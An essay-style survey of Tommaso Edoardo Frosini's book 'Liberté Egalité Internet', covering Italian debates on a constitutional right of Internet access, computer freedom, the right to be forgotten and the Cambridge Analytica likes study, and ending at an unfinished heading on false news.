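# Tommaso Edoardo Frosini's book "Liberté Egalité Internet" and its reception

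## The author, the earlier essays and the three editions

*Liberté Egalité Internet* is a collection of essays on the Internet and constitutional law by the Italian jurist Tommaso Edoardo Frosini. The Naples publisher Editoriale Scientifica published it in 2015, with a second edition in 2019 and a third in 2023. Frosini's main claim is that the Internet enlarges the freedoms that constitutions already protect. He concludes that people have a right to get online and that the state must make that right effective. He also prefers broad constitutional principles to detailed regulation of the network, a preference that has grown stronger in his recent writing.

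Frosini works in comparative public law, which compares how countries organise government and protect rights. He held a chair at the University of Sassari in 2003, had moved to Suor Orsola Benincasa University in Naples by 2011, and was co-editing the journal *Percorsi Costituzionali* in 2014. He has also published books on voting (2002) and constitutionalism (2011), but he keeps returning to the Internet. In announcing *Diritti e libertà in Internet*, a collective volume on online rights with more than thirty contributors, Bassini (2017) names Frosini as one of its four editors.

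### Computer freedom

Frosini dedicated the book to his father, Vittorio Frosini, a philosopher of law. Raffiotta (2016), in a review also titled *Liberté Egalité Internet*, describes Vittorio as the first scholar in Italy to work on computers and law, and dates his ideas on the subject to 1965. The title of Tommaso Edoardo's "The legal horizon of artificial intelligence" (2022) echoes that of his father's "The legal horizon of the Internet" (2000).

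The main inheritance is a doctrine from 1981, when people worried about large computers holding files on them. Vittorio called it computer freedom (*libertà informatica*). *Il diritto costituzionale di accesso ad Internet* (Frosini, 2011) divides it into two halves, modelled on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's negative and positive liberty. The negative half is a right to keep certain personal facts out of the public domain. The positive half applies once those facts are in somebody else's computer, and lets the person find out what the file contains, correct it, and add or remove entries. If a bank's database lists a debt that a customer paid off years ago, the negative right stops the bank from publishing the entry, and the positive right lets the customer see it and have it corrected.

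Italy's data protection law of 1996, together with European rules, then gave people control over data held about them, in paper files as well as electronic ones. Vittorio took his idea further in 2000, writing that with the Internet, computer freedom had become an active claim, "not freedom from but freedom to", meaning the freedom to use computers to send and obtain information of every kind.

That is a big jump, because a right over the file that a bank keeps on someone has little in common with a right to communicate with anyone in the world, except that both involve a computer. Frosini treats the extension as proof that his father's theory is still current. A sceptic could answer that the name now covers a second right, which constitutions already protect as freedom of expression.

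In Italy, Article 21 of the Constitution provides that protection. It lets everyone express their thoughts in speech, in writing and by any other means, and it rules out censorship of the press, but it bans publications and performances contrary to public morality. Article 21 protects a liberty in the classic sense, which the state respects mainly by not interfering.

The first paragraph of Article 3 makes citizens equal before the law. The second orders the Republic to remove the economic and social obstacles that limit freedom and equality in practice and so prevent "the full development of the human person". This requires the state to act, for example by building schools and paying doctors, and lawyers call a claim to this kind of provision a social right. Frosini treats Internet access as both a freedom and a social right, since free speech online is worth little to someone who has no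 connection.

### The essay of 2003 and Pace's criticism

Frosini took up his father's doctrine in "Tecnologie e libertà costituzionali" ("Technologies and constitutional freedoms"), an essay he later reprinted in the book. A Spanish version, *Nuevas tecnologías y constitucionalismo*, appeared in a Colombian law journal in December 2003. In it, Frosini (2003) begins by stating his conviction that technologies develop freedom and that freedoms have grown because of technical progress. He then asks whether the freedoms that technology creates need new constitutional clauses, or whether judges can find them in existing ones.

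Frosini answers that both routes work. For the first, he goes through recent constitutions. The strongest cases are in Latin America, where *habeas data*, named after habeas corpus, lets people go to court to see and correct records about themselves. He lists eight countries whose constitutions provide for it directly, including Brazil, Colombia and Argentina. These clauses support the doctrine of 1981 much better than that of 2000, because they mostly concern files. If the freedom to send and seek information is supposed to be new, it is awkward that he has to support it with what look like ordinary free-speech guarantees, such as Article 29 of the Russian constitution of 1993 and Article 16 of the Swiss one.

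The second route is through United States law. In 1996 Congress restricted indecent material on the Internet, and on 26 June 1997 the Supreme Court struck the law down under the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of 1791. Frosini reasons that since the Court could apply a two-century-old text to a technology its drafters could not have imagined, it makes more sense to fit technology to the constitution than the reverse. He also concludes that the First Amendment now guarantees computer freedom. This goes further than the judgment as he reports it, in which the Court applied the existing right of free speech to a new medium. "Computer freedom" is Frosini's own name for the result.

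The jurist Vincenzo Zeno-Zencovich had already questioned whether the same reasoning would work in Europe, objecting that American free-speech law is peculiar and that European texts, including Article 21, expressly leave obscenity unprotected. Frosini replies in a footnote that Article 21 was "badly prepared" for new technologies, just as it had been for radio and television, and that judges and legislators had adapted it to broadcasting. He doubts that a law against indecent content online could survive, even with the support of the morality clause. His reply makes clear how he would like judges to read the article, but the article still contains that clause.

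The essay ends with politics, the subject on which Frosini is most hopeful. He welcomes electronic voting, including from a home computer or with a television remote control, and expects it to remove the errors, manipulation and fraud of paper ballots. He concedes that voting from home would need safeguards for the freedom of the vote, but offers no evidence that it would be harder to manipulate than paper. His position on regulation was milder in 2003 than it later became. He wanted the European Union to adopt common rules for the Internet, as long as they secured its free use, and he rejected the slogan of free networks in a free cyberspace because he thought freedom always needs institutions to protect it.

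Throughout the essay, it is hard to see what a separate computer freedom adds if Article 21, properly read, already covers what people do online. Frosini wrote in 2003 that holding on to the traditional contents of the freedoms of communication and expression had become forced, and that computer freedom was the new constitutional freedom of the technological society. In 2006 two specialists in Article 21, Alessandro Pace and Michela Manetti, criticised the essay in the volume on that article that they wrote for a standard commentary on the Italian Constitution.

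Frosini calls the criticism polite but clear and cites page 160, without saying what it was. He mentions it in his 2011 essay in a note to the words "computer freedom", which also cites the pages of the earlier essay that explain the doctrine, so the doctrine was probably the target. He offers no counter-argument, but one change in the 2011 essay could be read as a reply. He reused the passage on computer freedom almost word for word, but replaced the two sentences about forced contents and the new constitutional freedom with a more modest suggestion, that recognising computer freedom could lay the first stone of an Internet bill of rights. Frosini does not connect the change with Pace, and it may have had other causes.

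Twelve years later, in *L'ordine giuridico del digitale*, Frosini (2023) acknowledges the criticism again. This time he names only Pace and attaches the note to a different passage, on the right to know what governments are doing. He again restates his view without defending it.

The same note mistakenly dates the early essay to 2000. Frosini elsewhere gives 2003, issue 3 of the journal *Il diritto dell'informazione e dell'informatica*, pages 487 to 504. Olivetti (2020), in *Diritti fondamentali e nuove tecnologie*, a survey of the Italian debate, gives the same year and issue. The essay's contents also rule out 2000, since the Spanish version discusses an American ruling of April 2002 in its main text and cites a European judgment of 6 November 2003 in a note. That citation could be a late addition to the translation, but the discussion of the 2002 ruling is part of the argument.

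### The editorial of 2014

The book's title first appeared on Frosini's (2014) editorial *Liberté, egalité, internet* for *Percorsi Costituzionali*, in an issue largely devoted to freedom on the Internet. Frosini opens by arguing that, in the twenty-first century, one measures a state's hostility to liberalism by what it does to the Internet. His first example, then only weeks old, was Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government had blocked Twitter and YouTube. A law of February 2014 also obliged Internet providers there to remove unwanted content and collect users' data, including their emails, or lose their licences.

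Frosini compares such barriers to a new iron curtain, and blogs and videos to samizdat, the banned texts that Soviet dissidents copied by hand. He takes these governments' fear as confirmation of the Internet's "liberal vocation". His examples do not fully support that inference. A government that blocks a website expects trouble from it, but the Turkish law also made the network an instrument of surveillance, which is useful to an illiberal state. Frosini had granted in 2011 that technology can serve a despot as easily as an enlightened ruler, but he argued that policy in a liberal constitutional state ought to steer it towards individual freedom. That argument concerns what states should do with the network and does not depend on the network having a vocation.

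The editorial also cites an estimate by the OpenNet Initiative, a consortium of universities, that at least 74 countries censored their own citizens online. Frosini describes the usual techniques of filtering, blocking particular addresses, and tampering with the directory that turns a site's name into an address. Bangladesh closed news sites and arrested people for "digital crimes". Belarus kept an up-to-date blacklist, and in China search engines removed references to political instability.

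Among the democracies, France and Germany censored material on Nazism and the Holocaust. In 2013 the French authorities ordered Twitter to take down antisemitic content, and France also blocked sexist and homophobic material and content that discriminated against disabled people. Frosini says that the map of censorship does not separate stable democracies from new totalitarian regimes, but this undermines his own test. If any censorship counts, France fails along with Belarus, and the test no longer identifies illiberal states. If the French bans are acceptable, the test depends on the purpose of a restriction and the legal checks on it, and he does not discuss either. Summarising the book in a review two years later, Raffiotta writes that freedom of the Internet distinguishes liberal democracies from totalitarian regimes, without mentioning the French or German cases.

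Frosini ends with the motto, in which the Internet replaces fraternity. He leads up to it by discussing America and France, where he says constitutionalism arose. Courts in both countries have applied eighteenth-century texts to the Internet, the First Amendment in America and Article 11 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man in France. He writes that governments used to control citizens by controlling information, and that this has become harder. Liberty and equality correspond to the two parts of his argument, free speech and publicly guaranteed access. He does not explain what has happened to fraternity. Raffiotta accepts the comparison with the French Revolution at face value, calling the spread of the Internet a comparable social and legal revolution.

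Unlike the English version, Frosini's Italian text of *Liberté, egalité, internet* also introduces the other articles in the issue. These include articles on pluralism, access, privacy and the right to be forgotten, and one by Frosini on the Internet as a legal order, an idea he returns to in his later work.

### What went into each edition

The first edition had 192 pages and cost 14 euros. Raffiotta gives the fullest account of it, though a very admiring one. Besides computer freedom and access, the book covered freedom of communication, association, assembly and enterprise, electronic voting, and the right to be forgotten. Raffiotta quotes a sentence that ranks access with schooling, health care and social security, which also appears in both the 2011 essay and the 2014 editorial, and a passage on the two birthplaces of constitutionalism, which matches the editorial. The book therefore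 included at least part of these texts from the start.

Frosini, an optimist, had the bad luck to publish the first edition around the time opinion of the computer revolution was turning. Olivetti observes that the revolution had seemed largely positive on balance for more than a quarter of a century, but that pessimistic judgments had gained considerable ground in the five years before his survey.

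The best evidence about the second edition, published in Naples in 2019, is in Frosini's own footnotes. His *Il Costituzionalismo nella Società tecnologica* (2020) places the 2003 essay at page 19 and the discussion of access from page 49, with the argument for access as a claim to public services at page 60. A Spanish translation, *Libertad, Igualdad, Internet*, came out in Mexico City in the same year. Mexico was a natural place for it, since Latin American constitutions supplied much of the evidence for computer freedom.

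The third edition, also published in Naples, dates from 2023 and is the latest on record. Frosini confirms that it reprints the 2011 essay on access. It is less certain what the second and third editions added to the first. His 2023 article still cites pages 49 and 60 for the discussion of access. This may be because the older chapters did not change, or because he reused much of his 2020 article, including its notes, and so kept the second edition's page numbers.

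## The first edition of 2015: a constitutional right of access to the Internet

Frosini wrote his essay on access for a round table in Rome on 30 November 2010, part of the Italian session of the Internet Governance Forum, a discussion body set up by the United Nations. The day before, at the opening of the event, the jurist Stefano Rodotà had proposed a new article of the Constitution giving everyone an equal right to get online. Marina Pietrangelo, who edited the proceedings, *Il diritto di accesso ad Internet*, admits in her introduction that she first took the proposal for a provocation. She observes that her contributors, who included Frosini, preferred to interpret the Constitution as it stood. In the essay and in the passages of the first edition that Raffiotta quotes, Frosini argues that the right already exists and that lawyers can find it in the present articles.

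### From free speech to access

Frosini begins with newspapers, radio and television, which people used to need to reach a large audience. He thinks that lawyers came close to equating freedom of expression with these media. With the Internet, people no longer need them. Anyone who opens a website becomes their own printer, editor and publisher, without having to join a professional order as Italian journalists must. Frosini adds in brackets that this holds only for people with a computer and a connection, and his argument for a right of access develops from this qualification.

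In the 2014 editorial, Frosini concludes that Internet access is an essential part of exercising freedom of expression, because people can speak online only if they can get online. He argues that Article 21 has naturally grown into a guarantee that everyone can freely access the means of spreading ideas, today chiefly the Internet.

Italian case law is an obstacle to this step. In judgment no. 59 of 1960, on broadcasting, the Constitutional Court separated the right to express one's thoughts from any right to use a particular medium. Allegri (2016), in *Riflessioni e ipotesi sulla costituzionalizzazione del diritto di accesso a Internet*, takes the resulting question from the constitutional lawyer Pasquale Costanzo, who asks why the Internet alone should come with a right to use it if it is one medium among others.

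One reply is that the judges of 1960 were dealing with scarce frequencies. Only a few stations could broadcast, whereas a new website takes nothing away from the others. Costanzo accepts this point, according to Annamaria Poggi's essay on his work, *Diritto a Internet o diritto alla libertà di manifestazione del pensiero?*, and concludes that the law may not put obstacles between people and the network. But this protects only people who can already get a connection. It does not oblige the state to connect anyone else, just as freedom of the press has never obliged it to hand out printing presses.

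### Access as a social right

Frosini's second argument concerns people without a connection. He reasons that people increasingly deal with public authorities online, and so exercise their rights as citizens there. He therefore considers Internet access a social right on a par with schooling and health care. He wants the state to spend public money on it and guarantee it as a universal service, the telecommunications term for a service that must reach everyone at an affordable price.

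Frosini relies on two Italian statutes. The "Stanca law" of 2004, on disabled people's use of computers, recognises everyone's right of access to all sources of information, including electronic ones, and ties disabled people's access to online public services to the equality principle in Article 3 of the Constitution. The Digital Administration Code of 2005 lets citizens pay public offices and write to them electronically, and requires the offices to equip themselves for this. Pietrangelo rates the Code less highly, because its general right to use technology covers only communications with the administration, and the state commits itself only to promoting initiatives to teach people to use computers.

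Frosini's clearest foreign example is Finland, where a law in force since 1 July 2010 made Internet access a legal right. All 26 operators in the country had to be able to supply every permanent home and office with at least one megabit per second. Finland thus created a social right to access by ordinary statute, specifying the minimum speed and the companies responsible for providing it.

The Italian Constitutional Court had a chance to recognise such a right in 2004, in a case about a state scheme to help young people buy computers. The government's lawyers urged it to treat access to computing as "a true social right". Allegri attributes that phrase to the Court, but Pietrangelo's account of the judgment shows that it comes from the government's argument and that the judges did not take up the point. They approved the scheme because it served the development of culture, a task that Article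 9 gives the Republic. Frosini reports this reasoning correctly. It allows the state to subsidise computers but does not entitle young people to demand a subsidy.

In the editorial, Frosini also cites Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, which had found that 34% of Italians had never used the Internet, against 36% of Greeks and 41% of Bulgarians. He adds that only 21% of Italians used the public administration's online services, compared with a European average of 41%. Italian connections averaged 4.9 megabits per second in the third quarter of 2013, while those in the Netherlands, Switzerland and the Czech Republic exceeded 11.

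Italy was clearly lagging, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the premise of the argument. If about four in five Italians did not use public services online, digital citizenship in 2014 was still mostly a forecast. The 34% who had never gone online also include people who did not want to or did not know how. Frosini compares this figure with the 79% of European households that had a connection, which is a different measure. Cheaper connections would have helped some of the people who had never gone online, and lessons would have helped others. He mentions spending on both but does not explain which an individual could claim as a right.

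### The other freedoms

Frosini rereads the rest of the Constitution's freedoms in the same way. In Raffiotta's description of the book, communication can now carry images, and people can associate and assemble in virtual places. A new business has lower start-up costs and needs fewer intermediaries to reach its customers. Citizens have more places to argue about politics, and could vote electronically.

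In most of these cases, technology makes an existing freedom easier to use. A shop that sells online may find more customers, but its owner has the same guarantee as before under Article 41, which protects private enterprise. Harder legal questions arise where the Constitution has different rules for different freedoms, and the 2011 essay discusses these only briefly. Frosini observes that someone online may speak, correspond, join a group and meet others within a few minutes, and he raises the possibility of a "holistic model" of freedom.

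The Constitution, however, protects private correspondence under Article 15 and public expression under Article 21, with different safeguards, so a message to a group of five hundred people has to be classified under one or the other. According to Poggi, Costanzo puts email under Article 15 and other online communication under Article 21. He also thinks that freedom of association extends easily to the network, since the members of an association never had to gather in one place.

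Freedom of assembly is harder to apply to the Internet. Article 17 requires organisers to notify the authorities before a meeting in a public place, and Frosini does not explain in the essay what would count as a public place online.

### What the two courts decided

Frosini relies mainly on one American and one French judgment to show that judges are already developing a right of access. The American one is *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court ruling against the ban on indecent material that he had discussed in 2003. Congress had meant the ban to protect minors, but the judges objected that it restricted speech according to its content. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, they also gave online speech the same strong protection as print, rather than the weaker protection given to broadcasting.

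The challengers in that case wanted to keep the government from interfering with what people said online, not to obtain a connection. The Court agreed with them, presuming that regulation of content is more likely to hinder the exchange of ideas than to encourage it. A lawyer might extend that reasoning to a rule against cutting people off from the Internet. It is much harder to derive a right to a publicly funded connection, especially from the First Amendment, which restrains the government and does not require it to provide anything.

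The French case is more relevant because it concerned disconnection. The law, usually called Hadopi after the authority it created, required subscribers to ensure that nobody used their connection to infringe copyright. If a subscriber breached this duty within a year of a formal warning, a committee of the authority could suspend the connection for two months to a year, during which the subscriber could not sign up with another provider. Members of the National Assembly referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel, the French constitutional court, before it took effect.

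In *Decision no. 2009-580 DC of 10 June 2009* (2009), the Conseil constitutionnel reasoned from Article 11 of the 1789 Declaration, which protects the free communication of ideas. It held that online services had become so widespread, and so important for democratic life, that "this right implies freedom to access such services". It accepted that Parliament could restrict this freedom to protect copyright if the restriction was necessary, suitable and proportionate.

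They objected mainly that the committee was not a court, yet could cut off anybody's Internet access, including at home. They also rejected the rule requiring subscribers to prove that somebody else had fraudulently used their connection, because it presumed subscribers guilty. They left in place the duty to watch over one's connection, and the committee could still prepare cases for the courts.

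The Conseil therefore gave people a freedom to go online and protected it against an administrative body, but did not require the state to connect anyone. Frosini partly concedes this in the 2011 essay. He first writes that the judges identified "a sort of" fundamental right, and later grants that they did not consider access a fundamental right in itself. Allegri finds the decision unclear on the question and notes that another constitutional lawyer, Paolo Passaglia, disagrees with Frosini's reading.

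The judgment that best supports Frosini's argument comes from Costa Rica, but he gives it much less space. On 30 July 2010 the constitutional chamber of its Supreme Court held that public authorities must promote and guarantee universal access to the new technologies. The judges cited the Conseil as having treated access as a basic right, which went further than what the French judges had written. But even here, in the passage Frosini quotes, the failure at issue was a delay in opening the telecommunications market. A state can correct that by letting companies compete, without supplying connections itself as it supplies schools.

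Foreign court rulings thus provide good support for a right not to be arbitrarily cut off from the Internet. To argue that the state must also provide access, Frosini has to rely mostly on Article 3 of the Italian Constitution, which requires the Republic to remove economic and social obstacles.

### Whether to amend the Constitution

Because so little case law supports the social right, writing it into the Constitution looks like an obvious remedy. Rodotà's proposed Article 21-bis would have given everyone equal access by "technologically adequate" means that removed every economic and social obstacle. According to Allegri, Rodotà thought only international rules could govern the network effectively, but worried that Italian courts might meanwhile treat it as a space without law. Within days, a group of senators turned his text into a bill.

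Frosini gives his objections in a footnote. He is uneasy about changing the first part of the Constitution, which lists rights, and he expects judges reviewing statutes to struggle with the phrase "technologically adequate". The second worry is reasonable, but it also applies to his own theory. If access is already a social right, a judge will eventually have to decide whether a speed of 4.9 megabits satisfies it, without even that phrase as a guide.

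Other lawyers disagreed about where the right belonged. Alessandra Valastro, another contributor to *Il diritto di accesso ad Internet*, also considers access a social right but thinks Article 21, on free speech, is too narrow for it, because people go online for work and health care as well as to express themselves. She derives the right from Articles 1 to 3 and fears that a clause in Article 21 would weaken the right's connection with equality. Gaetano Azzariti welcomed Rodotà's idea and wanted the right placed inside Article 21.

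Two Senate bills of 2014 differed in the same way. One would have added a paragraph to Article 21, and the other a new Article 34-bis, right after the article on schooling.

In July 2015, the year of the book's first edition, a Chamber of Deputies committee led by Rodotà published a Declaration of Internet Rights. Its second article calls access a fundamental right, keeps the words "technologically adequate", and makes public institutions responsible for overcoming digital divides. The Declaration has no legal force, so it did not settle whether the Constitution needed changing. Costanzo thought no change was needed. If Parliament insisted on one, he would have added little more than a reference to "analogue and digital" means of expression in Article 21, and a sentence on the freedom to inform and be informed.

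### Poggi's objection

Poggi sides with Costanzo and argues against Frosini's articles, but does not cite the book. Like Frosini, she thinks the existing Constitution is enough. But she argues that the Internet has only "renewed" an old right, the freedom of expression in Article 21, rather than produced a new one. This rules out computer freedom as a separate right, but leaves the first half of Frosini's case for access largely intact, because he also starts from Article 21.

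She disagrees mainly with the idea of a social right to access. She quotes Frosini's comparison of access with education, health and social security, and replies that it confuses a right with the means of satisfying it. People have a right to education and health, she writes, not to schools and hospitals. She argues that the Constitution names what it protects and leaves the means to Parliament and the administration because means change over time, as the arrival of the Internet shows. If Parliament does too little, the remedy is a political fight in Parliament. She adds that imposing one tool on everybody could violate personal liberty, which is a fair point about those among the 34% who did not want to go online.

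The example of the school is weaker than it looks. Article 33 orders the Republic to establish state schools of every type and level, and Article 34 opens them to everyone, so the drafters expressly wrote a means into the Constitution when they thought it important enough. The Constitution has no such express provision for the Internet, which supports Rodotà's case for an amendment more than it supports Frosini's.

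Costanzo adds that a social right is difficult to enforce. The legislature decides whether, when and how much to provide, and it is hard to see what a constitutional court could do if the legislature did nothing. Frosini does not address this problem in the 2011 essay, but Giovanna De Minico, who defends a right to a fast connection, does. She bases the state's duty on the articles of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights that deal with elderly people, disabled people and remote areas. Where a statute falls short of that duty, she would have the Constitutional Court set Parliament a deadline for correcting it. Costanzo does not think that the Charter settles the matter, and Poggi agrees with him.

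Poggi proposes another way to guarantee a connection. Since 2001, Article 117 has made the national Parliament responsible for the "essential levels" of services that everyone in Italy must receive, whatever their region. She suggests treating the Internet as one of these services, in support of freedom of expression. Like Frosini's plan, hers would create a public guarantee, but Parliament would set the level of service and could revise it as technology changed. Frosini would give a family without broadband a constitutional claim even before Parliament acted, although he does not say how they would enforce it.

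### Raffiotta's review

Raffiotta's 2016 review discusses none of these disputes. He calls the book "celebrated" and its title intelligent, and credits Frosini with a complete charter of rights on the Internet. He acknowledges that people can also suffer violations of their rights online and that the law must protect them. But in his summary of Frosini's position, the benefits overshadow the harms. He does not ask how to weigh the two and raises no objections of his own.

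He is more confident than Frosini about the two court decisions. He writes that Frosini demonstrates the right of access with them, and that the judges went as far as to identify a constitutional right. He leaves out the concession about the Conseil in the 2011 essay. He expects difficulty only with the right to be forgotten, where he thinks the cases in the book, such as *Google Spain*, are only the first of many.

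## Privacy, the right to be forgotten and the power of platforms, 2014 to 2019

Most of the freedoms in Frosini's book are strengthened when information travels further and lasts longer. People claim privacy and the right to be forgotten to hold information back, so these rights test his view that the Internet enlarges freedom. He supports both and derives them from his father's concept of computer freedom.

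In his 2020 article, Frosini begins the history of privacy with the "right to be let alone". Two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, proposed it as a defence against intrusion in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1890, after newspapers described the lavish parties at Warren's house in Boston. Once computers could hold files on everybody, people also needed a say in who collected their data and how. Frosini now describes privacy as a right to control one's own data, which is close to the positive half of computer freedom.

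He thinks the Internet made that control much harder to exercise. A database formally has someone in charge of it, but the Internet sends personal data around the world at once. Amazon tracks what people buy, and phone companies know who is near whom. According to Frosini, Facebook's users click "like" or leave a comment almost three billion times a day, and the company can use these to build profiles for commercial or political purposes.

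In 2023, Frosini wrote that the law should protect privacy only when it really matters. He argued that some data are public by nature because people put them online themselves, and that control should concentrate on the most sensitive data. This passage is not in the 2020 article and may not be in the book either. The proposal has some practical appeal, since a regulator that polices every shopping list has less time for medical records. But it works only if regulators can tell sensitive data from harmless data, and his own example of Facebook likes makes that doubtful.

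### Google Spain

The right to be forgotten is older than the Internet. As Raffiotta explains in his review, people used to claim it when somebody republished old news that discredited them. Search engines made the problem worse, because anyone can now piece together a stranger's past in a few seconds.

The leading case concerned a Spaniard, Mario Costeja González. A Google search for his name led to an old notice in the newspaper *La Vanguardia* announcing the auction of his property over social security debts. EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain* recounts that he first asked the newspaper to take the notice down, without success. The dispute with Google then reached the Court of Justice of the European Union.

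In *Google Spain v AEPD* (2014), the CJEU held that a search engine must, under certain conditions, remove links from the search results for a person's name, even if the linked page is lawful. The page stays online, and other search terms may still lead to it. The person applies directly to the search engine. As a rule, their rights outweigh the company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page through their name, but the public's interest can prevail, for example if the person has a role in public life.

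In *Google e il diritto all'oblio preso sul serio*, an essay he wrote soon after the judgment, Frosini (2019) calls the judgment a watershed and reads it as an application of computer freedom. He sums it up as the victory of personal rights over the right to information and companies' economic rights. This summary is stronger than the passage he has just quoted, which makes an exception for public life.

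Frosini is more enthusiastic about a different remedy he finds in two judgments of Italy's Court of Cassation from 2012 and 2013, in which the website's owner keeps the story but updates it. If a newspaper's archive reports an arrest, for instance, the newspaper would add that a court later acquitted the suspect. Frosini praises the remedy's "surgical precision" and justifies it with the maxim that a truth nobody has updated is not a truth.

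Frosini admits that adding context would not have helped Costeja. The auction notice needed no update, and the only objection was that it had stayed online too long. Added context can correct a misleading impression, but someone embarrassed by an accurate record needs the link removed from search results. Frosini wants people to have both remedies, but he doesn't say how a judge should choose between them when the publisher would rather add a note and the person wants the link removed.

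Di Ciommo, in *Internet e oblio*, finds the duty to remove links unconvincing and says it conflicts with the case law of the Court of Cassation and the European Court of Human Rights. Frosini himself cites the relevant judgment of the European Court. In July 2013 that court refused to order the removal of a defamatory article from a Polish newspaper's website, although Polish courts had already found the article unlawful, and said that judges should not rewrite history.

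I think *Google Spain* conflicts less with the European Court of Human Rights than Di Ciommo suggests, because the Court of Justice let the newspaper keep its page online. The ruling differs more from the Italian cases, which put the duty on the website's owner, who can check the story, rather than on a search engine that did not write it.

Frosini is uneasy that a European court has given Google, a private company, what he calls a quasi-constitutional function. After the ruling, Google published a request form and announced that it would balance each person's privacy against everyone's right to know. It also appointed an international advisory committee, which held public meetings in Madrid and Rome. This arrangement fits awkwardly with Frosini's wish for the Internet to regulate itself as far as possible, because he has in mind rules made by users, not a company ruling on their requests.

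### Dignity and the limits of removal

Frosini grounds the right to be forgotten in human dignity, and his 2020 article refers readers to the book's second edition (from page 103) for this argument. Article 1 of the German Basic Law makes dignity inviolable, and he considers it the foundation of every right connected with the development of the person. On this view, people have a claim to their good name and to an identity that matches who they are now, so their past should not obstruct their present life.

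Frosini also calls dignity non-negotiable, which is hard to reconcile with the cases. Courts weigh the right to be forgotten against the public's interest, so a politician may lose a case that a private citizen would win. Perhaps dignity explains why the right exists, while courts determine how far it extends by ordinary balancing. Frosini does not draw this distinction, so his account implies a stronger right than the courts recognize.

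The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, put the right to be forgotten into legislation in 2016. Article 17 lets people have their data erased when, for example, the data are no longer needed for their original purpose, the processing was unlawful, or the person has withdrawn consent. The holder can refuse when keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression and information. Frosini welcomes the article and compares the change to a move from common law, which judges develop case by case, to the written codes of civil law.

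The regulation did not settle the geographic scope of removal. The French data protection authority, CNIL, had ordered Google to remove links from every version of its search engine. In *Google v. CNIL*, the CJEU (2019) held that Google in principle had to remove them only from the versions for EU member states. Frosini calls the judgment "a sort of step back" for the right to be forgotten and a step forward for Google.

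His account leaves out two parts of the ruling that soften it. First, where necessary, the search engine must also prevent or at least seriously discourage users in the EU from reaching the links through its foreign versions. Second, although EU law does not require worldwide removal, 5RB's *Google v CNIL*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, points out that it does not prohibit it. According to *Google v. CNIL and the Right to Be Forgotten*, an article in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, a national authority can still weigh the interests and order wider removal where appropriate.

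Frosini's regret about the limit is also odd, because his 2014 editorial attacked governments that control what people can find online. An order from Paris to hide a page from readers in Buenos Aires would have a better motive, but it would still let one country's authority decide what the rest of the world can find. He could defend worldwide removal as a matter of dignity, but he would have to explain why countries with other ideas of dignity should not have the same power over European readers.

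Frosini briefly considers the opposite problem, which he calls the right to be remembered. When someone dies, their emails, photographs and accounts often remain with companies that may refuse to give relatives access, even when shown a death certificate. He suggests that people could leave their passwords to a trusted person, with written instructions on what to destroy and what to hand over. He presents this as a solution lawyers still need to work out.

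### Democracy and the 68 likes

"Internet e democrazia" ("Internet and democracy") appeared in a law journal in 2017 and starts at page 211 of the second edition. In the 2020 article, Frosini restates its position that the Internet is an opportunity to improve democracy, especially by letting more people take part. Better-informed citizens can put their views to politicians directly, and he expects politics to become more "horizontal", with fewer decisions handed down from above. He calls this "new mass democracy", his father's phrase, and distinguishes it from the mass regimes of the early twentieth century, which left individuals passive.

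Frosini cites the legal philosopher Mauro Barberis, who blames the digital revolution for most of today's populism, but thinks the fear of a "dictatorship of the web" is exaggerated. He says people once had the same fears about television, with little foundation. This is a weak reply in Italy, where a media owner, Silvio Berlusconi, became prime minister and lawyers argued for years about what that had done to democracy.

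Frosini repeats the hopes for electronic voting that he expressed in 2003. He adds that parties could hold their primaries online instead of at street stalls, and that voting from home might reduce abstention and save money.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal is the main exception to Frosini's optimism. He writes that Facebook gave its users' data to this company, which used them to sort voters into categories. More precisely, an outside researcher's app collected the data and the researcher passed them on. CBS News reported that the company was interested in what people had "liked", such as music, films, food and books. Frosini cites unnamed psychologists for the claim that 68 likes are enough to identify a user's skin colour with 95% accuracy, sexual orientation with 88% and politics with 85%. He concludes that Facebook knows people's political opinions and that "the vote is no longer secret".

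The percentages come from *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). The researchers condensed a huge table of users and likes into a smaller number of patterns, then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to predict each trait from those patterns. Some of the links were strange. According to the University of Cambridge, liking curly fries went with a high IQ.

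Frosini's version closely matches a sentence in Motherboard's *The Data That Turned the World Upside Down*, which refers to "an average of 68" likes. Discover reported that the 58,466 volunteers in the study had an average of 170 likes each. Sixty-eight was the median, meaning half of them had fewer, and not a threshold at which a person's traits become known.

The percentages also measure something narrower than he suggests. Given a Democrat and a Republican picked at random, the model correctly identifies which is which 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 95% is for telling African Americans from white Americans. The 88% is for telling gay men from straight men, so it does not cover women.

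Distinguishing between two people in a pair is much easier than identifying individuals, especially members of a small group. If the model's scores follow ordinary bell curves, a cut-off that picks out 40 of the 50 gay men in a group of 1,000 men will also pick out roughly 200 straight men, so most of the men it labels as gay would be straight. The political result is less lopsided because the two American parties are similar in size, but little can be inferred from it about Italy, which has many parties.

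Even a perfect prediction of someone's party would not reveal their vote. A secret ballot prevents anyone from checking how a person voted, which protects voters from bribery and threats. Party workers have always guessed at votes from a person's job or neighbourhood, and likes allow a better guess of the same kind. By 2023 Frosini had softened the sentence to say that the vote "might no longer be" secret, free and personal. This is an improvement, because Article 48 of the Constitution requires a vote to be free as well as secret, and the danger to freedom seems greater. Michal Kosinski, who never worked for Cambridge Analytica, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that his later research had found psychological targeting effective for mass persuasion.

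Voting from home threatens secrecy more directly, since a husband or an employer can stand next to the voter and watch. Frosini asks for safeguards, but he does not connect the two subjects, and he worries more about Facebook's guesses than about someone watching the voter.

The study does show that privacy law needs to protect more than sensitive data. Users' likes for films and snacks indicate their politics fairly well, and Frosini says the law should give information about a person's politics the highest level of protection. But the protection he proposed in 2023 would not cover the likes themselves, because they seem trivial and users publish them voluntarily.

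### False news and platform power

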